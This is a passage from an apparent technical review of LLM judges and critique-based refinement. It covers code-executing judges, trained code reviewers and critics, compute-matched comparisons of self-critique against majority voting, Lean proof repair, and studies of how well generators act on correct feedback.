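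Even leading models differ a lot in how many errors they find. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), models looked for faulty steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 did best, with a balanced F1 score of 83.9, about ten points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the faulty steps.

### Letting the judge run code

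When reading an answer isn't enough to assess it, a judge can run code. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, TIR-Judge, to write Python while it reasons. The judge writes some reasoning and a short program, a sandbox runs the program, and the judge reads the output before continuing. It can do this up to three times before giving its verdict.

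The training data contain about 26,000 examples with a known better answer, from mathematics and code to chat and safety. The reward depends on three conditions:

- It is 1 if the verdict is right, the format is correct and the code ran without errors within the limit.
- It is 0.1 if the verdict is right but one of the other conditions fails.
- It is 0 if the verdict is wrong.

For chat and safety questions, the judge earns the full reward only if it runs no code, so it also learns when code is unnecessary.

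One version, TIR-Judge-Zero, learns without examples from a stronger model. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it produces several judgments of each case. The researchers keep one successful judgment per case, preferably one with few program runs. They then fine-tune the original model on these judgments and repeat the reinforcement learning.

The table shows accuracy on pairs. The MATH and MBPP+ columns come from the same benchmark as J1's results.

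| Judge | Runs code | MATH | MBPP+ | CodeJudgeBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | No | 80.2 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, no extra training | Yes | 85.2 | 54.3 | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Yes | 94.0 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| RM-R1 7B | No | 91.2 | 60.5 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| RRM 32B | No | 94.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 85.5 | 86.5 | 66.5 | 75.4 |
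| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 87.5 | 85.2 | 66.3 | 74.6 |

Without training, access to Python helped Qwen3 in mathematics but made it worse on code, where one would expect it to help most. After training, it improved in all four columns. RRM 32B, which is four times as large and reasons only in text, still scored higher in every column. Running code therefore looks more like a way to make a small judge competitive than a requirement for judging well.

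Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TIR-Judge on the same data with code execution turned off. The version that could run code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, and slightly less accurate on chat and safety. This is better evidence than the table, because the two judges differ only in their access to Python. But TIR-Judge starts from Qwen3 with long thinking turned off. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 8B averaged 65.6% on CodeJudgeBench with thinking on. If the two studies scored the benchmark the same way, turning thinking on could by itself produce more than half of TIR-Judge's gain on it.

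The largest gains came on tasks that require exact counting. In one example, a user asked for a letter in capitals with at least 40 Os. Qwen3 8B counted by reading and got 23 for the first response and 20 for the second, so it concluded that both had failed. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 and 60, and found that only the first response was entirely in capitals.

Not all stronger models benefit from tools either. *AgentHorizon* (2026) had judges assess whether agents had completed long tasks on a computer. Tools for inspecting the agent's record raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% when it judged directly and 70.4% with tools. Even seeing the correct result can distract a judge. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judgments of agents' tool calls, showing judges the correct result lowered agreement with the reference verdicts by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4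 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Reviewing a change to a large program

A short function is easy to run on its own, but a change to a large program may break code in another file, and a reviewer given only the changed lines can't check for that. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models.

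Given only the changed lines of code, GPT-5 found many serious bugs but also raised many false alarms. When it could search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical bugs (higher recall) and raised fewer false alarms (higher precision). Simply reporting more or fewer suspicions usually improves one at the expense of the other. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

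The deployed reviewer gives up some recall for precision, because developers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. At 20%, the average saving is 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the reviewer should withhold the comment. A judge used for training can be more sensitive, because no developer has to read its false alarms.

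Trębacz and colleagues also argue that checking code takes less computation than writing it, because finding a correct change may require a long search, while one well-chosen test can show that a change is wrong. They reran the reviewer on known bugs with smaller limits on its reasoning, and it still found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. This supports the first view, with two reservations. An earlier reviewer had found these bugs before people confirmed them, so the experiment leaves out bugs that were too hard for a reviewer to find. The reviewer is also the same underlying model as the generator, so the result shows that checking takes less computation, but not that a weaker model can do it.

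As the limit tightened, recall also fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people, which fits the finding that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. In use, 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex led to another change, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Developers often found the comments worth acting on, but these figures don't measure how many of the comments were right.

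### Training on test results

Running code for every judgment can be slow, especially if a repository needs many packages installed first. An alternative is to run the tests during training so that the judge learns to predict their results. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a coder and a critic together in this way.

For each problem, the coder writes eight programs and a sandbox tests them. The critic reads each program, writes a short diagnosis and gives a probability that the program passes. Its training rewards accurate predictions, higher scores for passing programs than for failing ones, and the right type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong import. The coder then learns from

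advantage = A + α · ρ · S

Here A is how far the program's test result lies above the average of the eight, and S is the same for the critic's score, both measured in standard deviations. The weight α is 0.5, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for these eight programs. If ρ is 0.8, a failed program the critic scores one standard deviation below average loses an extra 0.4, while one it scores half a standard deviation above average gets 0.2 back. The coder can then learn that one failed program was closer to working than another. If the critic's scores don't match the tests, ρ is near zero and the coder learns from the tests alone.

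A drawback of this safeguard is that when all eight programs fail, the scores cannot correlate with the results, so the critic presumably adds nothing to training on the problems where the coder most needs help.

Qwen3-8B averaged 44.9% on six programming benchmarks after reinforcement learning on test results alone, and 48.3% with ExecuCritic. It averaged 46.5% when a scalar reward model replaced the written diagnosis, and 46.0% with the critic but without the correlation. The critic was also better calibrated than one that had only a prompt. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual pass rates was 6 percentage points, compared with 21 for the prompted critic.

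The coder still relies on tests after training, however. It writes eight programs, and the critic picks three to run in the sandbox, which Cao and He define as running the hidden tests. If all three fail, the coder reads the critique of the best one and tries again. If the same tests score the final program, the loop is using them to decide when to stop, which inflates the absolute scores.

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a judge for settings where no tests are available. It reads the full record of a coding agent's work, up to 64,000 tokens, explains what went well or badly and states whether the agent resolved the issue. GPT-5.5 wrote the first training explanations by comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue. Reinforcement learning then rewarded verdicts that matched the test results. These are the results on 43,445 attempts at new issues, in percent:

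| Judge | Accuracy | Successes recognized | Failures recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained as a judge | 57 | 85 | 0.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 66 | 67 | 62 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78 | 85 | 64 |

The untrained model reasons at length but recognized only 51 of 14,704 failures. A judge that approved everything would be right 66% of the time, because 66% of the attempts succeeded, and this would match the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The fine-tuned model is still far more useful because it recognizes most failures. Even the final judge misses more than a third of the failures, and 31% of the attempts it reports as failures actually succeeded.

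All the attempts came from one agent, so the judge may have learned that agent's habits. Hu and Chong haven't yet tested whether the judge's explanations are accurate or help an agent recover.

### Why not simply run the tests?

One objection to using tests to train a judge is that the tests can replace it. Cao and He's comparisons give this objection some support. When they could run only two programs per problem, using a trained critic to choose which to run reached 41.5%, against 40.9% without a critic. With eight runs, using the critic reached 42.5%, against 44.3% without one. A critic that only ranks programs is therefore most useful when only a few can be run.

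But tests are often missing. *Aletheia* (2026) points out that self-contained programs with tests are scarce even in curated collections of competition problems, and that automatically generated tests often miss cases. SWE-ABS found that existing tests can be incomplete too. If no test for the second-largest function includes a list with a repeated maximum, only a judge that comes up with such a list will find the bug.

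A failed test also gives little information about how to fix the code. The message "Expected 3, got 5" doesn't identify duplicates as the cause, and a generator could respond by adding a special case for [5, 5, 3]. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with CTRL, critiques based on test results helped the generator more than the raw results did. The judge explained failures that the tests had already detected.

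A judge that can run code could do more by proposing a new test when the existing ones pass, but it would have to supply the expected output itself. If it wrongly gave 5 as the expected output for [5, 5, 3], the repaired function would fail the test, and the generator might put the bug back.

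## Whether a critique is worth more than another attempt

The computation used to critique and revise an answer could instead be used to solve the problem again from scratch. An improvement after revision therefore doesn't show that the critique was a better use of that computation. In JETTS, picking among separate answers usually beat refinement, but the two methods didn't use the same amount of computation.

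A fair test has to give critique and repeated attempts the same number of tokens. If one solution takes 300 tokens, and three rounds of critique and revision bring the total to 1,500, the revised solution should be compared with a majority vote over five separate solutions.

A fair test also has to keep the right answer hidden from both methods. Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 problems right, and revision fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 15% of its right ones. Revision then lowers the score from 60 to 59. If the experimenter uses the answer key to stop revision whenever an answer is right, the same critiques raise the score to 68, because only the 40 wrong answers are revised.

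*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that reported gains from self-correction often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Without access to the correct answer, asking a model to correct itself often made its answers worse.

### Seven methods against repeated sampling

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, applied both controls to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. The seven methods were:

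- an ordinary step-by-step solution
- a solution that starts with a plan
- Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its solution three times
- Reflexion, in which the model judges its solution and tries again only if it thinks the solution is wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always does three rounds
- best-of-eight, in which the model picks one of eight solutions it has written
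- a debate, in which three copies of the model read each other's solutions, revise their own and then vote.

Mirzaei counted every token the model generated, including critiques and reflections, and compared each method with majority voting at the same number of tokens. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and votes over different numbers of these solutions gave a curve of accuracy against tokens used, from which Mirzaei took the matching point for each method. With the 3B model on GSM8K, for example, Self-Refine used 1,436 tokens per question, almost five times as many as a single solution. It got 83.3% of questions right, while voting with the same number of tokens got 88.1%.

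The two smaller models ran all seven methods and the 7B model ran four, which makes 36 comparisons. No method reliably beat voting in any of them, and ten results were reliably worse. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-eight, which all have the model inspect its own work, fell below voting in all 18 of their comparisons. These are the accuracies for the two methods that rewrite solutions:

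| Model and questions | One solution | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
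| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single ordinary solution. Either the three rounds changed hardly any final answers, or they corrected as many as they made wrong. Even with larger models, at 7B, the two rewriting methods trailed voting by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

Picking a solution did improve with size. Best-of-eight starts from eight finished solutions, so Mirzaei could compare the model's pick with a majority vote over the same eight. The model's pick was worse by 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5B and by 5.3 and 17.3 points at 3B, but only by 2.0 and 1.3 points at 7B, where the difference could be noise. The gap seems to have narrowed because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. When the two disagreed and one was right, the 7B model was right 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500.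 A larger model could still beat the vote, but only if it were right in more than half of such cases.

With ordinary Reflexion, the smallest model (1.5B) judged its first solution correct on all 300 questions, so it never revised anything. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K, 3.9 points above the baseline using the same amount of compute. That difference is within the noise, but someone who saw only the score might have credited reflection. The 3B model accepted its first solution on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 ones.

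The statistical evidence is weaker than the count of ten suggests. Mirzaei corrected for multiple comparisons within each combination of model and question set. Correcting for all 36 at once leaves two significant results. With 150 questions, the experiment also can't reliably detect differences below about five points, so critique could still have a small benefit.

The results also depend on the limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions before the final answer, and Mirzaei marked these wrong. The cutoff hurts voting less, because only some of its samples have to finish. On the 109 MATH-500 questions where every 7B solution finished, best-of-eight beat voting by 2.7 points, a significant difference, instead of trailing it by 2.4. Self-Refine was still 4.5 points behind voting, but that gap was no longer significant. The excluded questions tend to be longer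 and harder, so neither analysis is clearly right.

These results cover small models prompted to criticise their own answers. None had the training on revisions that CTRL's critic had, and none read criticism from a stronger model. The questions also suit voting, which would be a much weaker alternative to critiques on code.

### Refining eight solutions or sampling a hundred

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue that extra computation helps more when it improves existing solutions. In their method, the model writes eight solutions, and in each of four rounds it continues or rewrites each solution, criticises it and corrects it. The final answer is the majority vote over the eight corrected solutions. They also ran the method without the critique, so the model corrected each solution directly.

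| Model and questions | Vote over eight solutions | Refined without critiques | Refined with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AMC | 17.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

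The gains over voting look large, but the method uses far more computation. Each refined solution takes 13 model calls, so the method makes 104 calls per question, while voting makes 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions, not the computation.

In these six rows, the model also keeps between 54% and 92% of the improvement when it corrects its solutions without criticising them first. On MATH-500, the critiques add 1.2 points for the larger model and 2.4 for the smaller one, but require an extra call in every round.

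Bilal and colleagues' example of a helpful critique is not very convincing. The problem asks for an angle x in an isosceles triangle, and the answer is 28°. The solution had this answer from the start, but its second round misused a theorem about exterior angles. The critique objected and proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which gives x = −34°, and it referred to a right angle that the problem doesn't mention. The model didn't use the equation and wrote a cleaner derivation of 28°. Another of the eight solutions had the right answer after the second and third rounds but ended with 112°, and the critique didn't point out the change.

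Two months later, much the same team published a comparison at equal computation. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) ask when a model should keep revising a solution and when it should start a new one. Their model revises with a fixed prompt and no randomness, so if a revision reproduces the solution exactly, every later revision would too. The method then keeps that solution's answer as one vote and uses the remaining computation to start a new solution.

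With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this matched majority voting on three of five sets of competition problems and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. Revisions take computation that voting uses to generate more solutions. On MATH-500, the adaptive method collected about 16 solutions per question and voting about 97. Both scored about 84.6%, while the earlier method scored 81.6% with 104 calls. The set-ups differ, so the three-point gap is only a rough guide, but a vote over about a hundred solutions looks at least as good as refining eight.

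The adaptive method does save time. Voting can generate solutions in parallel only up to the number of available slots, while revision can check many tokens of unchanged text at once. On one GPU, the median MATH-500 question took 78.5 seconds with the adaptive method and 176.5 seconds with voting, with the same accuracy.

Revision can also recover the right answer when the most common answer is wrong, which voting can't do. One problem is to identify the curve (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10. Multiplying by 4 gives (x − 6)² + 4y² = 40, which is an ellipse, but many solutions stop at the original form and call it a circle. Voting chose the circle by 34 to 27. One solution still ended with "circle" after two revisions, even though the second had derived the ellipse equation. The third revision kept that derivation and changed only the conclusion. After enough solutions had gone through revision, the ellipse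 won by 13 to 5.

Whether such repairs are worthwhile depends on how often revision also breaks correct answers. Bilal and colleagues calculated net repair, the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, divided by the number of revisions. Across models and question sets, net repair correlated at 0.76 with the adaptive method's advantage over voting. Voting was ahead by 8.7 points on average when net repair was negative, and the adaptive method was ahead by 1.3 points when it was above 0.25%.

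Some of this advantage came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In two settings with Gemma-4, only 37% to 41% of the original solutions put the final answer in the required box, compared with 98% to 100% after revision. Better formatting could also explain part of the 1.5B model's jump from 29.4% to 55.6% in the earlier paper, but that paper doesn't report how many answers were in the wrong format.

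Writing a critique first made the adaptive method slightly worse on MATH-500. With a single prompt that asked for a corrected solution, revision fixed 663 wrong answers and broke 357 correct ones. When the model wrote a critique before correcting the solution, it fixed 244 and broke 258, and final accuracy was 1.5 points lower. On the other question sets the difference was within the noise. The small benefit from critiques in the earlier paper is compatible with this result, because there the critiques were added on top of the existing budget, whereas here they took up budget that could have been used in other ways.

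Starting over sooner helped on some problem sets. Bilal and colleagues tried a rule that starts a new solution as soon as a revision leaves the final answer unchanged, even if the wording changes. On OlympiadBench, this raised accuracy by 2.2 points over waiting until a revision exactly matched the previous version.

### A supervisor that comments on every step

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) reports much better results for critique. A supervisor model labels each step of a solution as correct, partly correct or incorrect and writes what to change. The generator then revises the solution for up to four rounds, keeping the steps labelled correct.

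Chen compared this with a vote over five solutions and with a version of Reflexion in which the supervisor sees only the final answer and comments on it in general terms. The tests were AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Vote over five solutions | General comments | Comments on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 89.9 | 86.4 | 94.9 |
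| AIME 2025 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.7 | 37.9 | 50.0 |

Comments on each step beat voting by 5.0 points on GPQA and 8.3 on LiveCodeBench. The gap on AIME is too small to distinguish from chance with only 30 problems.

However, the comparison favours the critiques because the supervisor runs at higher reasoning effort than the generator. On GPQA, both are GPT-5.4, with the supervisor at high effort and the generator at low. The other two tests use smaller versions of GPT-5.4 in the same arrangement. The vote uses only low-effort solutions. By Chen's estimate, four rounds of critique also cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as the vote. A fairer comparison would spend that budget on high-effort solutions. One high-effort answer per question, with no critique, scored 92.8% on GPQA, about four questions short of the best result with critiques.

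The baselines look unreliable. The low-effort model scored 26.7% on AIME when it answered once and 88.9% when it voted over five answers. If each answer has a 26.7% chance of being right on average, the chance that at least one of five independent answers is right is at most 1 − 0.733⁵, or 79%. The expected score from voting can't be higher than that, even if one right answer is always enough to win. Something probably went wrong in the single-answer run, in which case the rise from 26.7% to 90.0% is weak evidence about the critiques.

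On LiveCodeBench, the vote picks the most frequent program and breaks ties at random. Since two programs are rarely identical, the vote probably picks one of the five at random most of the time. If so, the 8.3-point gap is measured against something closer to one attempt than to five.

Chen ran each experiment once and reported the best round, chosen afterwards. On GPQA, the first round of critique gave 87.9%, well below the unaided model. With other pairs of models, even the best round was worse than no critique in 6 of the 11 cases that had a score for the generator alone. GPT-OSS 20B solved 70.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems alone and at most 36.3% with critiques from Gemma 4 31B.

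Chen's explanation for the fall is that bugs in code show up when a program runs, so a supervisor that only reads the program can't describe them. But a supervisor that missed bugs would still leave correct programs alone. A fall this large means that revision broke many working programs, or that the loop spoiled their format.

Comparing general comments with step-by-step comments is more informative, because the same supervisor wrote both. Step-by-step comments led by 8.5 to 12.1 points. In one AIME example, the supervisor's general comment was to recheck the cases and try a different counting method, and the generator abandoned a sound approach. In the step-by-step comment, the supervisor confirmed steps 1 to 4 and pointed out that step 5 counted the case k = 0 twice. The generator subtracted 1 and got the right answer.

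### What the words add to "incorrect"

A revision can succeed just because the generator is told that its answer is wrong and produces a different one. To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment must include a comparison in which the only feedback is the word "incorrect".

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that reinforcement learning had improved as far as it could. The model failed all four attempts at 29% of about 4,000 mathematics training questions. It then revised each failed attempt using one of three kinds of critique, and a question counted as fixed if at least one revision was right. The first kind stated only that the solution was incorrect, the second added the right final answer, and the third, written by GPT-4o, went through the solution step by step.

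They then used the same critiques in a training method called Critique-GRPO. When all the model's solutions to a question are wrong, the model revises them after reading a critique and learns from both the originals and the revisions. The last two columns show average accuracy on eight tests after training, when the model answers without critiques.

| Critique | Failed questions fixed | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Qwen3-8B after training |
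|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards only | – | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "Incorrect" | 7.1 | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| "Incorrect" and the right answer | 6.9 | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4 | 47.1 | 68.3 |

With step-by-step critiques, the model corrected its answers to about eight times as many questions as when it was told only "incorrect". More attempts alone would be unlikely to have done this, since the model had already failed each question four times. Surprisingly, giving it the right final answer added nothing, so it apparently needed help with the method.

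But the critiques may have supplied the correct method as well as pointing out errors. In the published example, a problem about a sphere inscribed in a cone, GPT-4o's critique rejects the formula relating the two shapes, then outlines the correct approach and gives the final answer. A generator that succeeds after reading this could be following a stronger model's solution instead of repairing its own.

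The training results make it less likely that this explanation is complete. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques during training, almost the same as with critiques from GPT-4o. Longer critiques didn't help either. Qwen2.5-7B reached 47.1% with critiques of about 680 tokens and 46.0% with critiques of about 2,080.

The rows with critiques differ only in the critique, so they can be compared directly. The gain over rewards alone is harder to interpret, because Critique-GRPO also gives extra weight to correct revisions that the model would rarely have written. For Qwen2.5-7B, this weighting accounted for 3.1 of the 4.4 points gained with step-by-step critiques.

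### Repairing a proof or starting again

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) separates the effects of the parts of a repair prompt in formal theorem proving. The feedback is an error message from the proof checker Lean, so the error is always real, although the message may not explain the underlying mistake. For each theorem, Li and Li kept one failed proof fixed, varied what the prompt included, and let the model try four times. The table shows how many theorems the model proved at least once.

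| Prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover 7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Also says that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Also shows the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Shows the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Shows the failed proof and a similar error from another theorem | 27 | 12 |
| Shows the error message without the proof | 41 | 30 |
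| Shows another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

When the prompt includes the failed proof, the content of the error message clearly matters for Qwen, which produced 40 proofs with the true message and 27 with a false one. But the true message only offset the harm from showing the failed proof, and a fresh start still did slightly better, with 45. DeepSeek-Prover didn't benefit from the message at all.

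Both models tended to copy the failed proof when they saw it. Qwen reproduced it exactly in 16.6% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. Showing a failed proof of a different theorem did little or no harm, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the problem. Showing the old answer with only the word "incorrect" can therefore be worse than a fresh attempt, and a critique that does better than "incorrect" alone may only be undoing the harm of showing the old answer.

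Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 cases in which the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean and the error message revealed this. Adding the message raised the number of proofs from 8 to 25 in these cases, but only from 10 to 15 in the other 117.

Li and Li also let the models continue for up to 64 attempts on 11 theorems each, with ten runs per theorem. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of the runs when it saw its recent failures and their error messages, and in 62.8% when it started afresh each time. With so few theorems, this difference is uncertain. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%, so there is little doubt that it did better when it started afresh.

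Repair did not beat fresh attempts when both had the same token budget. For Qwen, an attempt with the history in the prompt used about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. With a budget of 200,000 input and output tokens, repair trailed fresh attempts by 25.9 points for Qwen and 73.5 for DeepSeek-Prover. When the researchers counted only output tokens, which favours repair, it only matched fresh attempts for Qwen.

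An LLM judge might help more than these error messages because it can explain a failure, not just report it, as Xie and colleagues' critic did with test results. But to be worth the extra compute in theorem proving, revising a proof with such a critique would have to work better than making a fresh attempt without the failed proof.

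## Whether generators act on correct criticism

In Li and Li's experiments, the proof checker's error messages were always correct, yet DeepSeek-Prover did no better when given one with its failed proof. A failed revision therefore doesn't prove that the critique was bad, because the generator may have ignored good advice or lacked the skill to carry it out. Most experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. In JETTS, for example, three of the four generators seldom revised for many rounds, which could be due to the critiques or the generators.

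Researchers can test this by giving the generator criticism known to be correct. Early results were encouraging. In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them!*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models were bad at locating mistakes in a chain of reasoning but could fix them when given their location. If this held generally, better critics would be enough to make refinement work.

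### Ten more tries with a well-informed critic

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on harder problems. When a solver model answers a question incorrectly, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes feedback. The second model sees the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where the dataset has one, a full worked solution. The solver then tries again, for up to ten rounds. The feedback may explain the error but not reveal the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it appears.

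In one example, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The solver correctly gets 35 after the first loss, but subtracts the 2 from 58 and answers 56. The feedback points out that the solver should have subtracted 2 from 35.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks, none of which involved programming, were AIME 2024, MATH-500, the science questions in GPQA, four sets of knowledge questions, five-digit multiplication, and the same multiplication in base 16.

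The researchers gave the Llama models three kinds of feedback: a statement only that the answer was wrong, the solver's own feedback, written after it saw the solution, and feedback from GPT-4.1 mini. Better feedback improved results substantially. Maverick solved 22 of the 30 AIME problems (73.3%) with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback and 14 when told only that its answer was wrong, a difference of 26.7 points.

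But the solvers made most of their gains in the first two to four rounds and stopped improving before they reached the target, which was the accuracy of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback it received. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no solver got above 20% on multiplication in base 16. The set-up favoured the solvers, because the loop stopped at the first right answer.

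The results on GPQA with the bare statement are perhaps the clearest evidence that solvers can fail to use correct feedback. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Maverick had up to ten more attempts after its first and still finished at about 86% accuracy. On roughly one question in seven, it apparently kept returning to options that the feedback had ruled out. Dongwei Jiang and colleagues observed that solvers often stuck to one or two options on multiple-choice questions generally.

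### What counts as resistance

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why Claude 3.7 still got some questions wrong after feedback. Depending on the dataset, o4-mini attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these errors to resistance, meaning that the feedback was sound but the solver didn't follow it. The share was 100% on AIME, about 72% on TriviaQA (trivia) and about 64% on MMLU Pro (exam questions from many subjects). It attributed most of the remaining errors to faulty feedback. On a sample that people also labelled, o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time.

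"Resistance" suggests that a solver could have corrected its answer, but the label also covers solvers that lacked the ability. A solver that is bad at base-16 arithmetic will still be bad at it after being told which line is wrong. The measured gaps can also be small in absolute terms, as 15 to 25 points on AIME is only about five to seven problems.

One of the published examples may also have a wrong answer key. The question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, and repeated this after feedback that hinted at another crop. Histories of the Green Revolution usually start with Borlaug's wheat, so the model may have been right.

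The researchers ruled out several possible causes. Solvers weren't more resistant on topics that were probably common in their training data, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The number of reasoning steps in a problem made little difference, and different solvers got stuck on different questions.

Jiang and colleagues changed their conclusion about confidence between versions of the paper. At first they measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the solver's first answer. On multiplication problems, this didn't predict which answers would improve. In the published version, they used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. By this measure, confident answers were harder to correct. The second result is more plausible, but the change shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure.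 Asking the solvers didn't help predict which answers would improve, because more than 95% of the time they wrote that they understood the feedback and would update their answers.

Some of the problem is that the solver repeats answers it has already tried. Sampling with more randomness in each round barely helped. Sampling 25 answers, discarding any the solver had already tried and picking one of the rest at random helped much more, although the scores still fell short of the target.

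*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents built on small models. After a tool call failed, all six models became more likely to write exactly the same call. With greedy decoding, they produced that call on 19% of the items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, whatever message followed it. DeepSeek-Prover's copying of its failed proofs looks like the same problem.

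### Feedback that lists what is missing

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a far more optimistic result. Its benchmark contains 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including 321 in mathematics, 163 in statistics and 142 in law. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. GPT-4.1 marks each response, which passes only if it satisfies every item.

In guided revision, the generator receives the items it failed, reworded as instructions. In self-directed revision, it receives no feedback and decides for itself whether to continue. These are the percentages of responses that passed at first and after four revisions:

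| Generator | First response | Self-directed revision | Guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 | 10.7 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Generators barely improved when they revised their answers on their own, but guided revision brought the best ones close to 100%. GPT-5 is an odd exception, perhaps because a 10,000-token limit cut off some of its responses.

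The guided scores pool all the domains, but Opus 4.1 failed only 16 problems in total, so it must have passed at least 305 of the 321 in mathematics, or 95%. In self-directed revision, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little in mathematics and statistics but improved more in law, whereas GPT-5 did well in mathematics and statistics and poorly in law.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both RefineBench and *Feedback Friction*, so newer models can't explain why the results differ. A more likely reason is that the feedback in RefineBench reveals more of the answer. Its checklists are written from reference answers, with instructions to include specific items, such as whether a response reaches a certain intermediate conclusion. Responses are then scored on the same items. In *Feedback Friction*, the solver had to work out the answer from an explanation of its mistake.

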